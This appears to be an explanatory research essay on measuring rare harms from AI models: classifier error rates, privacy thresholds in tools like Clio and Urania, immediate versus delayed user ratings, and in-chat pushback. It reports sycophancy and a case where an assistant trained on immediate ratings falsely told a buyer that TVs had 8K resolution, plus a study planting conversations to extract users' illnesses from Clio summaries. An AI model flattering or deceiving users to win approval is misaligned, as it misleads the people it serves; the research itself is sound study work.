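Grading errors matter more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose that 1 in every 10,000 chats is a severe case, and that a classifier catches 90% of severe cases (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99.9% of other chats (its specificity). In a million chats, it would flag 90 of the 100 severe cases and about 1,000 of the other 999,900 chats. Only about 8% of those 1,090 flags would be right, so an analyst who counted every flag as a severe case would report about 11 times the true rate.

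Such errors follow patterns. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged advice on job applications, programming questions that touched on security, and combat statistics from Dungeons & Dragons. They identified these errors by clustering the flagged chats and looking for groups that a second model rated harmless.

If the analyst knows the classifier's error rates, simple algebra can correct the total. Let p be the true rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. The share of chats that the classifier flags is then

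f = Se · p + (1 − Sp) · (1 − p),

where the first term counts the correct flags and the second the false ones. Solving for the true rate gives

p = (f + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1).

In the example, f is 0.00109, and the formula recovers the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But the analyst has to know the specificity extremely precisely. The table shows the estimated rate for the same flags when the analyst assumes slightly different specificities.

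| Assumed specificity | Share of other chats wrongly flagged | Corrected rate per 10,000 chats |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 6.6 |
| 99.91% | 0.09% | 2.1 |
| 99.90% (the true value) | 0.10% | 1.0 |
| 99.89% | 0.11% | −0.1, which is impossible |

An error of one hundredth of a percentage point either doubles the estimate or makes it negative. Errors in the sensitivity change the estimate far less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would raise the corrected rate only from 1.0 to 1.1.

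False flags also hide changes in the number of severe cases. If severe cases in the example doubled to 2 in 10,000, the share of flagged chats would rise from 0.109% to 0.118%, an increase of only 8%. A company watching the flag rate after an update could easily attribute the rise to chance.

The 0.076% rate in *Who's in Charge?* is open to the same doubt. False flags cannot exceed that total, but their share of it is still very uncertain. If the system caught 90% of severe cases and wrongly rated 0.01% of other chats as severe, the true rate would be about 0.073%, close to the published one. If it wrongly rated 0.05% of other chats as severe, the true rate would be about 0.029%, and most of the flags would be wrong.

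Sharma and colleagues' validation sample is too small to distinguish between these possibilities. A human labeller rated 50 English-language chats on all seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Opus matched the human rating exactly in 74% of them and came within one level in 96%. The team deliberately included extra severe cases. This helps test whether Opus recognises them, but it leaves fewer ordinary chats in which to look for false flags. Even 50 ordinary chats with no false flags would show only that the false-flag rate is probably below 6%.

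The 96% figure includes ratings that were off by one level, such as when Opus called a moderate case severe. These near misses can still change the totals. Opus rated about 6,000 chats in the sample moderate for reality distortion. If it had rated 5% of these severe instead, the severe total would have risen by about 300, or roughly a quarter.

The first screening step makes the problem more manageable. Only 110,233 chats reached Opus, which gave a severe reality rating to about 1 in 100 of them, compared with 1 in 1,300 for the whole sample. But the screener also discards some real cases. In a trial on 5,000 chats that users had rated, it discarded about 12% of those in which the full rating found something moderate or severe. It let through about 22% of the chats in that trial, compared with 7% in the December sample, so the two sets evidently differ and the 12% may not apply to the December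 sample.

The most direct check would be to have people read a few hundred of the severe chats and count how many deserved the rating. The privacy rules that make the study acceptable prevent this for the December sample, because no person reads the raw conversations. People can read chats that users have shared as feedback, but these may contain more problems than ordinary chats, which would make the classifier look more accurate than it is.

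Anthropic could instead use consenting users' chats to measure only false flags. Suppose people read 3,000 chats that had passed the screener and judged none severe, and Opus agreed every time. By the rule of three, the false-flag rate at that stage would probably be below 0.1%. At most about 110 of the 1,140 severe flags would then be false, if the 3,000 chats resembled ordinary ones.

The sycophancy rates for personal guidance are less sensitive to grader errors because the behaviour is much more common. If the grader caught 90% of sycophantic chats and wrongly flagged 5% of the others, the corrected rate would be 23.5% instead of 25% for relationships, and 4.7% instead of 9% overall. The rate for relationships would still be much higher than the overall rate, unless the grader is more likely to mistake warmth for flattery when the subject is emotional.

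## How privacy thresholds can hide rare severe harms

A severe harm can be so rare that no analyst ever sees it, however good the classifier. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*, Clio (now called Anthropic Insights) leaves out any group below its aggregation threshold, which requires each insight to represent "a meaningful diversity of users".

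### How a rare case disappears

Suppose once in every million conversations, an assistant encourages someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine because they believe they have a divine mission. A sample of 1.5 million conversations, about the size of the one in *Who's in Charge?*, would contain 1.5 such cases on average and would have a 22% chance of containing none.

If the cases formed a cluster of their own, it would be too small to show. *CLIOPATRA*, a security study of Clio (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026), gives 50 conversations as an example of Clio's threshold and reports that OpenAI publishes only results that combine 100 users. With a threshold of 50, the analyst would need about 50 million conversations if all the cases fell into one cluster, or 250 million if they divided evenly among five, such as medication, religion, sleep, work and family. At either size, each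 cluster would contain 50 cases on average, so it would fall short almost half the time. If all the cases fell into one cluster, a 95% chance of reaching 50 would require about 62 million conversations.

Requiring a minimum number of accounts also hides harm concentrated in one person. If an assistant feeds someone's delusion every day for two months, the 60 conversations still come from one account.

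In practice, the cases would probably not form their own cluster, because k-means puts every conversation in the nearest group, however poor the match. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built a simplified copy of Clio for comparison in *URANIA*, and the average cluster in that copy held about 150 conversations. Two cases could easily end up among 148 ordinary questions about side effects. This cluster would pass the threshold, but if the model writing its summary read a random 50 of the 150 conversations, it would have a 44% chance of seeing neither case. Even if it saw both, it is instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the conversations, not just one or two.

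A larger sample does not solve this unless the number of clusters grows too. With ten times as many conversations and the same number of clusters, the analyst would have 20 cases among 1,500 conversations, the same proportion as before.

The summary can also remove the details that made the harm recognisable. "Users discuss medication and spiritual beliefs" would be an accurate and suitably private title for a cluster made up entirely of these cases, but it would leave out that the assistant had told people to stop their treatment. If the analyst uses Clio to summarise only what each user wanted, the description may not mention the assistant's reply at all.

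### What differential privacy guarantees

A minimum cluster size is a rule of thumb, and how much privacy it provides depends on what an outsider already knows. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra record, such as one conversation. A method M, which includes some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

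Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The smaller ε is, the less any one record can change what gets published. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so a result with a 1% chance of appearing without your conversation has at most about a 2.7% chance with it. The second parameter, δ, is a tiny allowance for cases where that limit fails.

The system adds random noise to each count before publishing it. A common choice is Laplace noise, which makes large errors exponentially less likely than small ones. At ε = 1, the published count is typically off by one or two, which hardly matters for a group of 5,000 people.

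Noise in the count does not protect someone if the group's name gives them away. A category called "advice on leaving the Smith family commune" might exist only because one person asked about it. The system therefore has to select privately which groups to show, by adding noise to each count and publishing only the groups whose noisy count passes a threshold. When each user contributes to just one group, the standard threshold is

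τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

The formula comes from the worst case, a group with one member. This group is shown only if the Laplace noise exceeds τ − 1, which has probability ½ · e^(−ε(τ − 1)). Setting this probability equal to δ and solving for τ gives the formula. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, the threshold is about 14.

| People in the group | Chance that the group appears |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1 in 370,000 |
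| 5 | About 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

This threshold is below 50, so differential privacy does not necessarily hide more groups than a simple minimum size does. But the threshold rises quickly when a person can contribute to several groups, because the system has to divide its privacy budget (the total ε and δ allowed) among those contributions. With five groups per person and an even split, the threshold is about 75.

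However it is designed, a differentially private report must look much the same whether a harm has happened to two people or to nobody, which makes rare harms hard to detect. If an alarm based on such a report at ε = 1 goes off 1% of the time when there are no cases, it can go off at most about 7.4% of the time (e² times as often) when there are two. This limit loosens as cases accumulate, and with five cases it no longer rules out a reliable alarm.

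### What Urania and SHIP lose

Urania is Google's differentially private counterpart to Clio. It groups conversations with a private version of k-means, adds noise to each group's size, and skips groups that fall below a threshold. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts and gives only the most frequent keywords to another model, which writes the group's title. Because this second model is given no conversations, the privacy guarantee holds even if it fails to follow instructions to leave out private details.

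Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of chats. They measured coverage, the share of topics found by their simplified Clio that also appeared in Urania's summaries. Coverage was 0.907 without privacy noise. It fell to 0.723 at the loosest privacy setting, where the values of ε add up to about 17, and to 0.078 at the strictest, where they add up to about 5. The number of clusters fell from roughly 3,700 to 300 between those two settings.

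The first tightening of privacy is the most worrying for rare harms, because it removed only 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. The team suspects that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but could not tell which kinds.

The summaries that survived also became vaguer, losing detail that an analyst looking for harm needs. When a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the chat under Russian language support, while Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Language models judging the summaries still preferred Urania's in 62–70% of comparisons. The team warns that these judges may have mistaken breadth for quality, and that people might notice the missing detail.

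Urania can work well for common behaviour. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, used it on 2.1 million conversations in which people created or edited images with Google's Gemini. They reported about 800 clusters with a total ε of at most 0.04. Even with this formal guarantee, they kept a conventional threshold and dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations.

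In *SHIP*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) tried to recover some of the detail by starting from the analyst's questions. Their system identifies which attributes the questions need, such as topic and type of reply, and creates up to three levels of categories for each. Some categories come from the data and must pass a privacy threshold. A language model fills the gaps by generating plausible categories from general knowledge. SHIP then releases a table of artificial records that roughly preserve the patterns in the real ones.

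On a public set of ChatGPT conversations at ε = 1, SHIP's table yielded correct answers to 63% of factual questions, versus 6% for Urania's summaries and 45% for the best competing method. The test suited SHIP, which was designed to answer such questions. In addition, the reference answers for that dataset came from a language model that used three levels of categories, as SHIP does.

The model-written categories could help detect a harm that someone has already imagined. For example, the list could include "encourages stopping treatment" even if too few people had experienced it for the system to discover it from the data. But the system would keep the category only if its noisy count was at least 10, and would otherwise move its cases into "other". At the most detailed level, 12–16% of the conversations were in "other" or in "none", the label for chats that do not mention the attribute.

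SHIP also had trouble recording sequences of topics. In one artificial conversation, the user moved from programming to accounting, chemistry, a lawsuit and history. SHIP recorded only programming, probably because few conversations cover the same topics in the same order, even if each topic is common. Sycophancy also often builds over a sequence of messages, so a system that treats each complete sequence as its own category would miss most such cases.

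Neither evaluation looked for anything as rare as one case in a million. Chen and colleagues analysed about 17,000 of the ChatGPT conversations, so at that rate the expected number of cases is 0.017.

### Why companies keep thresholds strict

People who suffer rare harms are often easy to identify. A relative could recognise someone from a summary that mentions an unusual delusion, a medicine and a family quarrel. Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, also warns that people may stop asking assistants about mental health or domestic violence if they fear that their questions will appear in published analytics. This would harm users and leave safety researchers with less to study.

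Mehta planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and other traceable strings in 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations. When the cluster summaries quoted example conversations, 50 of the 52 clusters that contained planted strings leaked at least one. No strings leaked after he set a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and removed text that looked like an identifier. But the removal rules included patterns for the planted strings, so this result is weak evidence about whether identifying details that the rules don't cover would leak.

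The defences reduced the number of published clusters from 54 to 32. The 22 missing clusters held only about 7% of the planted strings, which suggests they contained a similarly small share of the conversations. A threshold can therefore remove much of the variety in a dataset while removing few of its conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues studied deliberate attacks. They assumed an outsider who knew a few facts about a target and could add their own conversations to the data. The outsider tried to make a cluster summary reveal the target's illness. The team ran the attack on a local copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's live system, and used artificial medical chats as targets.

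With the most vulnerable set of models, the attack confidently extracted the illness from 65% of the target chats. With Claude models, the rate was 17% when the dataset contained 1,000 other chats and 2% when it contained 100,000, even though the outsider knew more about each target in the larger test. Every illness extracted with Claude models was correct. Clio's automated privacy audit flagged none of the 163 leaking clusters that the team gave it.

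These results weaken the case for relying on minimum sizes, because a minimum of 50 conversations protects a person only if the other 49 come from real, unrelated users. Differential privacy did better. When the attack targeted Urania at ε = 25, a setting far too loose for a meaningful guarantee, only 15–51% of the illnesses it extracted were correct. At ε = 50, 58–100% were correct.

Annamalai and colleagues told Anthropic about the problem before publishing. Anthropic commented on how feasible such an attack would be, acknowledged the general risk, and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access to Clio. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* later described a pilot in which three outside institutions studied Claude usage through the tool, with an added privacy audit. Annamalai and colleagues report that the auditors could not reidentify any users,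 but say the audit did not consider whether outside researchers, or people they know, might plant conversations in the data. Nobody has shown that the attack works on the live system, where an attacker might have to add far more conversations, possibly millions.

### Finding rare harms at an acceptable cost in privacy

Lowering the threshold for everyone would be a poor solution because it would expose many harmless small groups to find a few harmful ones. The alternatives differ in what they show and whose privacy they put at risk.

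| Remedy | What it reveals | Cost in privacy | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that publishes only a rate | How common a known harm is | Very low for the published number | Harms nobody has defined |
| Oversampling of high-risk subjects | More cases, and details of some groups | Higher for people who discuss those subjects | Cases filed under other subjects |
| Longer collection | Groups that eventually pass the threshold | Software processes more chats, and the company may keep them longer | Short-lived problems |
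| Consented case review | The full exchange and how the harm developed | High for those who agree, and for others they mention | People who do not come forward |
| Secure access for outside auditors | Small groups, raw cases and classifier errors | More people can see sensitive chats | Whatever the auditors do not examine |

Publishing only a rate is the best option when someone has already described the harm. In 50 million conversations with 50 true cases, the privacy noise at ε = 1 would typically change the count by one or two, if each person counts only once. Chance variation in the number of cases is larger, at about seven. False flags are a far bigger problem, because a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.01% of ordinary conversations would add about 5,000 to the count. Tucker-Ray and colleagues used a version of this rate-only approach, asking 21 yes-or-no questions about each conversation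 and publishing only the percentage of "yes" answers in each cluster.

Oversampling means drawing more conversations from subjects where harm is likely. Suppose 75 million conversations include 75 severe cases, 60 of them in the 5% of conversations about health. A random sample of 1.5 million would contain 1.5 severe cases on average, while a sample of the same size drawn only from health conversations would contain about 24. That is still below a threshold of 50, but it would usually pass the differential privacy threshold of 14 if the cases stayed in one group. To estimate the overall rate, the analyst would also have to sample the other subjects and weight the results.

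Oversampling weakens privacy protection for the people in the oversampled group. Random sampling strengthens the privacy guarantee because an outsider cannot be sure that a given conversation was included. Chen and colleagues use the formula ε = ln(1 + r(e^ε₀ − 1)), where r is the fraction sampled and ε₀ is the privacy parameter for the analysis of the sample. With ε₀ = 1, sampling 2% of all conversations gives an ε of 0.03. Sampling 1.5 million of the 3.75 million health chats, or 40%, raises ε to 0.52.

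A large company may not need to collect conversations for long. A service with 100 million conversations a day produces 50 million in half a day, and running Clio on them would cost about $24,000 at the price Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024. A service that could analyse only 1.5 million a week would need 33 weeks to reach 50 million, or more than three years if the cases split among five clusters. By then, the model that caused the harm would probably no longer be in use. Repeated publication also weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. With weekly reports at ε = 1, the total could reach 52 in a year for someone whose chats appear in every report.

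This accumulation matters for dependent users, who may return to the same worry dozens of times. Urania guarantees privacy for a single conversation, so someone with 30 chats in the data gets much weaker protection. Liu and colleagues say that extending the guarantee to everything a user has written is an open problem.

Reading conversations that users have agreed to share requires no privacy threshold and can reveal a harm that nobody thought to define. A reviewer could see, for example, that the assistant first urged caution about the medicine and gave way after the user's third objection. But a user who still believes in the divine mission has little reason to report the chat, and a sister or doctor whom the user describes has not consented. Volunteered cases also cannot show how common a harm is. They are mainly useful for helping analysts learn what to look for, so that they can write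 a classifier and count the behaviour across all conversations.

Outside auditors could do more if they worked inside the company's systems and took away only approved findings. They could open clusters of two or three conversations, sample conversations from bland ones, and check whether a classifier's flags were right. In Anthropic's pilot, the outside teams received aggregate results instead. Each team's sample contained about 250,000 conversations, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, so it would contain on average 0.25 cases of a harm that occurs once in a million conversations.

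Access to raw chats would be riskier than access to summaries, because a careless or dishonest auditor could expose whole conversations. It would make sense to limit this access to a few people and to cases already flagged by a classifier, a complaint or a volunteered chat. The company also decides who gets access and what they may examine, unless the law gives auditors a right to the data.

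## Ratings given at once compared with judgements made later

A conversation usually ends before anyone knows whether the advice in it was good, so even an auditor who read every chat often couldn't tell. Immediate ratings have the same limitation. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to a plan for confronting their boss is rating how the plan reads, because they don't yet know whether it will lead to a pay rise or to losing their job. The company that runs the assistant can get a delayed judgement by asking again a week later. If approval has fallen a lot by then, the assistant may have won approval it had not earned.

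### What a fall in approval can mean

Suppose a company tests two styles of reply and asks users for their opinion at once and a week later.

| Style of reply | Approval at once | Approval a week later | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Plain | 70% | 60% | 10 points |

The flattering style scored 10 points higher than the plain style in immediate ratings but 10 points lower in later judgements. Approval fell by 30 points for the flattering replies and by 10 for the plain ones, perhaps because enthusiasm fades whatever the assistant does. The 20-point difference between these drops is therefore better evidence against flattery than the 30-point drop alone. The comparison is fair only if the company assigns users to the two styles at random, as *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) did for three weeks.

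The company should also link each person's two answers. If approval falls from 80% to 50%, 30% of users may have turned against the reply, or 50% may have turned against it while the 20% who had disliked it came to like it.

Later judgements also have faults. After a week, people may have forgotten what the assistant said and remember only how things went. People who know the outcome tend to think it was easier to foresee than it was. Luck also affects these judgements, since someone can take a sensible job offer and lose the job when the firm collapses. Some people defend advice because they acted on it. Luck should largely even out between two large random groups, but self-justification may not, because people who followed flattering advice may have more to defend.

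Some harm also produces no difference between immediate ratings and later judgements. Sharma and colleagues found that most of the Claude users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it expressed continued belief rather than regret. If these users still held the belief a week later, they would probably approve of the conversation again.

### Immediate ratings as forecasts

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) explains the gap by treating an immediate rating of advice as a forecast, which the assistant can influence. Suppose a television is worth 1 to a buyer if it meets their needs and −1 if it does not, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the chance that it meets their needs is p, its expected value is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1.

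Suppose the true value of p is 30%, which makes the expected value of buying −0.4. If an honest assistant explains this, the buyer doesn't buy and gets 0. An assistant that exaggerates might raise the buyer's estimate of p to 90%. The buyer then expects a value of 0.8, rates the assistant highly and buys a television worth −0.4 on average. Training on immediate ratings rewards the exaggeration because the rating depends on what the buyer believes. Ratings based on the outcome remove that reward because what the assistant says doesn't change how good the television is.

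In the team's training method, a language model simulates what happens after the user acts on the advice, and the evaluator rates the conversation after seeing that result. An inaccurate simulation can still help, provided that the assistant's own claims do not influence it.

Liang and colleagues trained small Llama models to give advice on shopping, restaurants and university courses, with a larger model playing the users. When they trained the shopping assistant on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of users' choices fell below zero. In one case the assistant claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution a customer needed, although neither did. The version trained on ratings given in hindsight said that none of the options had it.

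Two hundred participants then each shopped with one of two assistants and rated it after deciding whether to buy. Buyers later learned whether the item met their requirements and could return it. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

| Measure | Assistant trained on immediate feedback | Assistant trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
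| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

A company that saw only the first ratings could not have told these assistants apart. People who gave the hindsight-trained assistant higher first ratings also tended to have made better purchases. The team found no such relationship for the other assistant, so how far a company can trust immediate ratings may depend on how honest its assistant already is.

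The study is good evidence that a gap can expose misleading advice, but its conditions were favourable. Participants learned the outcome in the same session, before they could forget the conversation, and the outcome was a simple fact about a product. Advice about a quarrel with a sister rarely has such a clear outcome, and a model simulating the outcome might take the user's side, as the assistant did. Hindsight training also reduced general sycophancy only slightly. On one benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the version trained on immediate feedback 0.700 and the hindsight version 0.667.

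### How Claude users rated disempowering conversations

Immediate ratings from a real product can at least show whether users like conversations that might harm them. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues applied their disempowerment scales to 563,612 Claude interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Users had given 79.8% of them a thumbs-up. The approval rate was higher than this for interactions with moderate or severe potential for distorted beliefs, value judgements or actions, and this held consistently across subjects.

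The team also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened. Approval was still above the baseline where users had adopted false beliefs, but substantially below it where they had acted against their own values or accepted value judgements that were not their own.

That contrast is partly due to how the classifier works. The signs of distorted actions and value judgements often include regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to press thumbs-up. The signs of a false belief include accepting what Claude said, sometimes with thanks. The result still supports the narrower conclusion that people can be misled and satisfied at the same time.

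Timing may explain part of the higher approval of flagged conversations. The share of thumbs-up ratings rose from about 73% in December 2024 to about 84% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially from June 2025. If every flagged conversation had come from June or later, their expected approval would have been about 83%, three points above the baseline, even if users were indifferent to disempowerment. The paper describes a check by subject but none by month. Comparing flagged and unflagged conversations within each month would show whether timing explains part of the difference.

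A thumbs-up in this data applies to the whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Users also choose whether to rate at all, which adds bias.

Sharma and colleagues also examined whether the topics people talked about showed a preference for disempowering conversations. In months when mental health made up more of the rated conversations, the disempowerment rate within that subject was also higher, with a correlation of 0.92. For software development the correlation was −0.92. This is weak evidence of such a preference, because any two quantities that rise steadily over the same 14 months will be strongly correlated. They also note that the pattern could arise even if users disliked disempowerment in every subject, but disliked it less in some than in others.

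### What a preference model rewards

Approval influences an assistant mainly through the reward model, which Sharma and colleagues call a preference model. They tested whether a standard preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, would make Claude more likely to disempower users.

Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that ended with a message that could lead to a bad reply, such as a user asking Claude to decide for them. The researchers kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering replies from a smaller model instructed to validate users and take charge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each, and Opus judged which of them supported disempowerment.

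The test used best-of-N sampling, in which researchers generate N replies and keep the one the preference model scores highest. A larger N imitates stronger training. If the preference model favoured disempowering replies, they would become more common as N grew, but their share did not change substantially. This is less alarming than the thumbs data, though it also means the preference model did little to filter out disempowering replies. Training an assistant to score well on it might leave the assistant about as disempowering as before.

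The paper's examples show how hard the judgement is. In one, a user who is tired and hasn't eaten asks the assistant to "just decide for me" whether to keep working on a report. In the reply that Opus classed as disempowering, the assistant orders the user to eat, rest for ten minutes and then work for 45. In the other, it gives much the same advice, but adds that the user knows their own situation better and asks what sounds more doable. The preference model scored the first reply 0.838 and the second −0.139. On the usual scale for such scores, a difference of 0.977 means people would choose the first reply about 73% of the time.

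Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader was noisy and sometimes gave different ratings to replies with identical advice only because one included a phrase such as "but you know best". The near-neutral result may therefore be an average of harmful replies and harmless ones that happened to be direct.

### Do users want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues interpret the ratings in two ways. People may rate harmful replies highly because they react to how a reply feels before its effects appear. Or they may have a lasting wish to hand over some of their decisions, in which case an assistant that keeps returning the choice to them ignores what they want.

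Deference can be reasonable. People let doctors and accountants guide them, and the paper's framework does not treat deference as harmful in itself. A user who has a deadline and hasn't eaten lunch may have thought carefully about whether to let Claude plan the next hour.

This defence is much weaker for false beliefs. People who rely on an assistant for facts want them to be right, so when they approve of an answer that confirms a delusion, their approval cannot come from a considered wish to be misled. The defence is also weaker when the assistant knows too little. A user who asks Claude whether to leave their partner may assume that it can judge the relationship from one side of the story, and might withdraw the request if someone pointed out that assumption.

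Delayed judgements could help show whether users who let an assistant decide for them still endorse that choice on reflection. The assistant could first offer users a choice between a verdict and help thinking the problem through. Some weeks later, the company could remind those who chose a verdict that the assistant had heard only their side, and ask whether they would hand over the same decision again. If most said yes, their wish to defer would seem considered, but if most said no, the original thumbs-up would have rewarded something they object to on reflection. A yes from people who had relied on the assistant for months would still be inconclusive, because it might have shaped the standards they judge it by.

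On present evidence, users' wish to defer to the assistant is a good explanation for why they approve of being told what to do in small practical matters, but a poor one for why they approve when it claims baseless certainty about other people's motives.

### How a product could ask later

Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension called BITE that collects immediate and later ratings during ordinary chatbot use. When a conversation concerns one of nine subjects, such as travel or relationships, the extension asks the user to rate six qualities, including accuracy and trustworthiness. It then looks for a related event in the user's browsing or email, such as a hotel booking, and asks whether they would now rate the conversation differently. The browsing history stays on the user's computer unless they agree to share the part between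 the chat and the event.

Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations and collected second ratings for 71 of them, about 44 hours after the first. Trust changed most clearly, usually downwards, and participants said they had checked other sources or reconsidered their options. The study is weak evidence about chatbots in general because it had only eight participants and measured six qualities, with a p-value of 0.045 for trust. It does show that people can give delayed ratings without keeping a diary.

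Waiting for an event works better for bookings and purchases, which produce a confirmation email, than for the subjects where sycophancy is most common. A company gets no such notice when, for example, a user stops speaking to their sister. For personal advice, it would have to choose a delay in advance, and it could vary the delay at random to see when opinions settle.

Social media companies have long asked users for a more considered opinion than a click. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) describes a survey that Facebook introduced in 2019 with the question "Is this post worth your time?" YouTube asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars so it can measure the watch time they consider valuable, and says it doesn't want them to regret what they watched.

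*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) is the best account of how such surveys work in practice. It summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. The surveys usually go to a random sample, so a small group of very active users cannot dominate them as it can dominate likes. Users' answers can also contradict their behaviour. The paper quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, saying that people engage more with borderline posts "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

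Few people receive or answer any given survey, so platforms train models to predict the missing answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for about 4% of the variation. Predictions this weak can help rank millions of posts, but a company could not use them to determine whether a particular user had come to regret a particular piece of advice. Accuracy also varied by subject, so a model might predict answers about cat videos well but answers about politics poorly.

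The choice of question also matters. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a study by Meta researchers, proposes asking whether people intend to return to the platform for similar content. For an assistant, that question could reward flattery, just as return rates can. It would be better to ask whether the reply left out anything the user later wished they had known, and whether they would want the same kind of reply again. The survey should show the original reply to help users remember it, and ask separately how things turned out so that analysts can allow for luck.

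A week may also be too short a delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that when YouTube showed fewer "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and was rising after three months. Longer delays reduce privacy, because the company must keep a link between the user and the conversation. The user's partner could also see a reminder about a marital crisis.

In April 2025, OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, but it published no delayed ratings with that promise. The only ratings in *Who's in Charge?* are thumbs up or thumbs down. Outsiders therefore cannot use either source to calculate the gap between immediate ratings and later judgements for ChatGPT or Claude.

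### When only one user in five answers

In the example of the two styles, suppose everyone gave an immediate rating but only 20% answered a week later, and half of those who answered approved of the flattering reply. True approval in the whole group could then be anywhere from 10%, if everyone who didn't answer disapproved, to 90%, if they all approved. In general, if a share r of the group answers and a share a of those who answer approves, approval in the whole group lies between r·a and r·a + (1 − r).

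| Share who answer | Possible approval of flattering replies | Possible approval of plain replies |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10–90% | 12–92% |
| 50% | 25–75% | 30–80% |
| 80% | 40–60% | 48–68% |
| 95% | 47.5–52.5% | 57–62% |

Inviting ten times as many people would reduce random sampling error but would not narrow these ranges. The company would need answers from about 91% of each group to be certain that users later preferred the plain replies. It would need answers from about 82% to be certain that the flattering replies had the larger gap, because those replies also started 10 points higher.

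The extremes are unlikely, and the company can check how unlikely by comparing respondents' first ratings with those of other users. If respondents also approved of the flattering reply 80% of the time at first, they started with the same approval rate as everyone else. Their later experiences might still differ, because users for whom the advice turned out badly may have left the product or may be too embarrassed to reply.

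A more reliable remedy is to pick some of the silent users at random and pay them to answer. If 80% of them respond, the remaining 20% represent only 16% of the whole group. If the paid answers match the earlier ones, with 50% approving of the flattering replies and 60% of the plain ones, then approval across the whole group would lie between 42% and 58% for flattering replies and between about 50% and 66% for plain ones, leaving sampling error aside. These ranges still overlap, but the gap between immediate and later approval would be at least 22 points for flattering replies and at most 20 for plain ones.

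## Regret, pushback and correction inside conversations

Some users object without being surveyed, either as soon as they read a reply or days later, when they come back to tell the assistant that its advice went wrong. The company already has these messages, and they record the user's own objection. But most complaints are about ordinary mistakes, and users who are happy with flattery won't complain about it.

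### What users do when a reply fails them

The reactions below differ a great deal in how much they reveal about flattery. The examples are invented.

| Reaction | Example | Usual explanation | Value as a sign of flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrases the request | "I meant a summary for children" | The assistant misunderstood | Very weak |
| Corrects a fact | "The deadline is in May" | Ordinary error | Weak |
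| Asks for frankness | "Be honest, would you hire me?" | The user doubts earlier praise, or always asks this | Moderate if it follows praise |
| Objects to flattery | "Stop calling everything I write brilliant" | The user has noticed the flattery | Strong |
| Presses for agreement | "You're not listening, he is the problem" | The assistant was frank, or had misread the situation | Weak, but the next reply may be flattering |
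| Reports a bad outcome | "I sent your message and she blocked me" | Bad advice, flattery or bad luck | Moderate, depending on the earlier advice |
| Leaves | No message | The user was satisfied, bored or disappointed | None |

Analysts also have to look at how the assistant responds to a correction. Suppose it gives the right date for a battle, the user "corrects" it to the wrong one, and the assistant apologises and agrees. A program that counts corrections would record an error in the first answer, but the assistant's actual mistake was agreeing to the wrong date.

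Judging a bad outcome requires looking back at what the assistant did earlier in the conversation. "I wish I'd never texted him" counts against an assistant that wrote the text, but not against one that told the user to wait.

### User reactions in public chat collections

Outside researchers have studied such reactions in two public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a site where people try out and compare language models. WildChat contains chats that people shared in exchange for free access to OpenAI's GPT models.

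*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts user reactions into five kinds. One of the researchers read 300 LMSYS conversations, dropped those that were offensive or not in English, and found 101 reactions in 77 of the remaining 223. Users repeated or rephrased their request 37 times, asked for clarification 24 times, corrected the model 18 times, told it that it was wrong without explaining why 13 times, and praised it 9 times.

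None of the five labels covers flattery. A complaint about empty praise would probably fall among the 13 unexplained objections, and thanks for it would count as positive feedback.

The team ran an automatic detector on the whole collection and found that negative feedback was about 15 times as common as positive. They point out that correcting a model can get the user a better answer, while thanking it is less useful. By the same reasoning, someone whose relationship has already ended has little to gain from telling a chatbot that its advice was bad.

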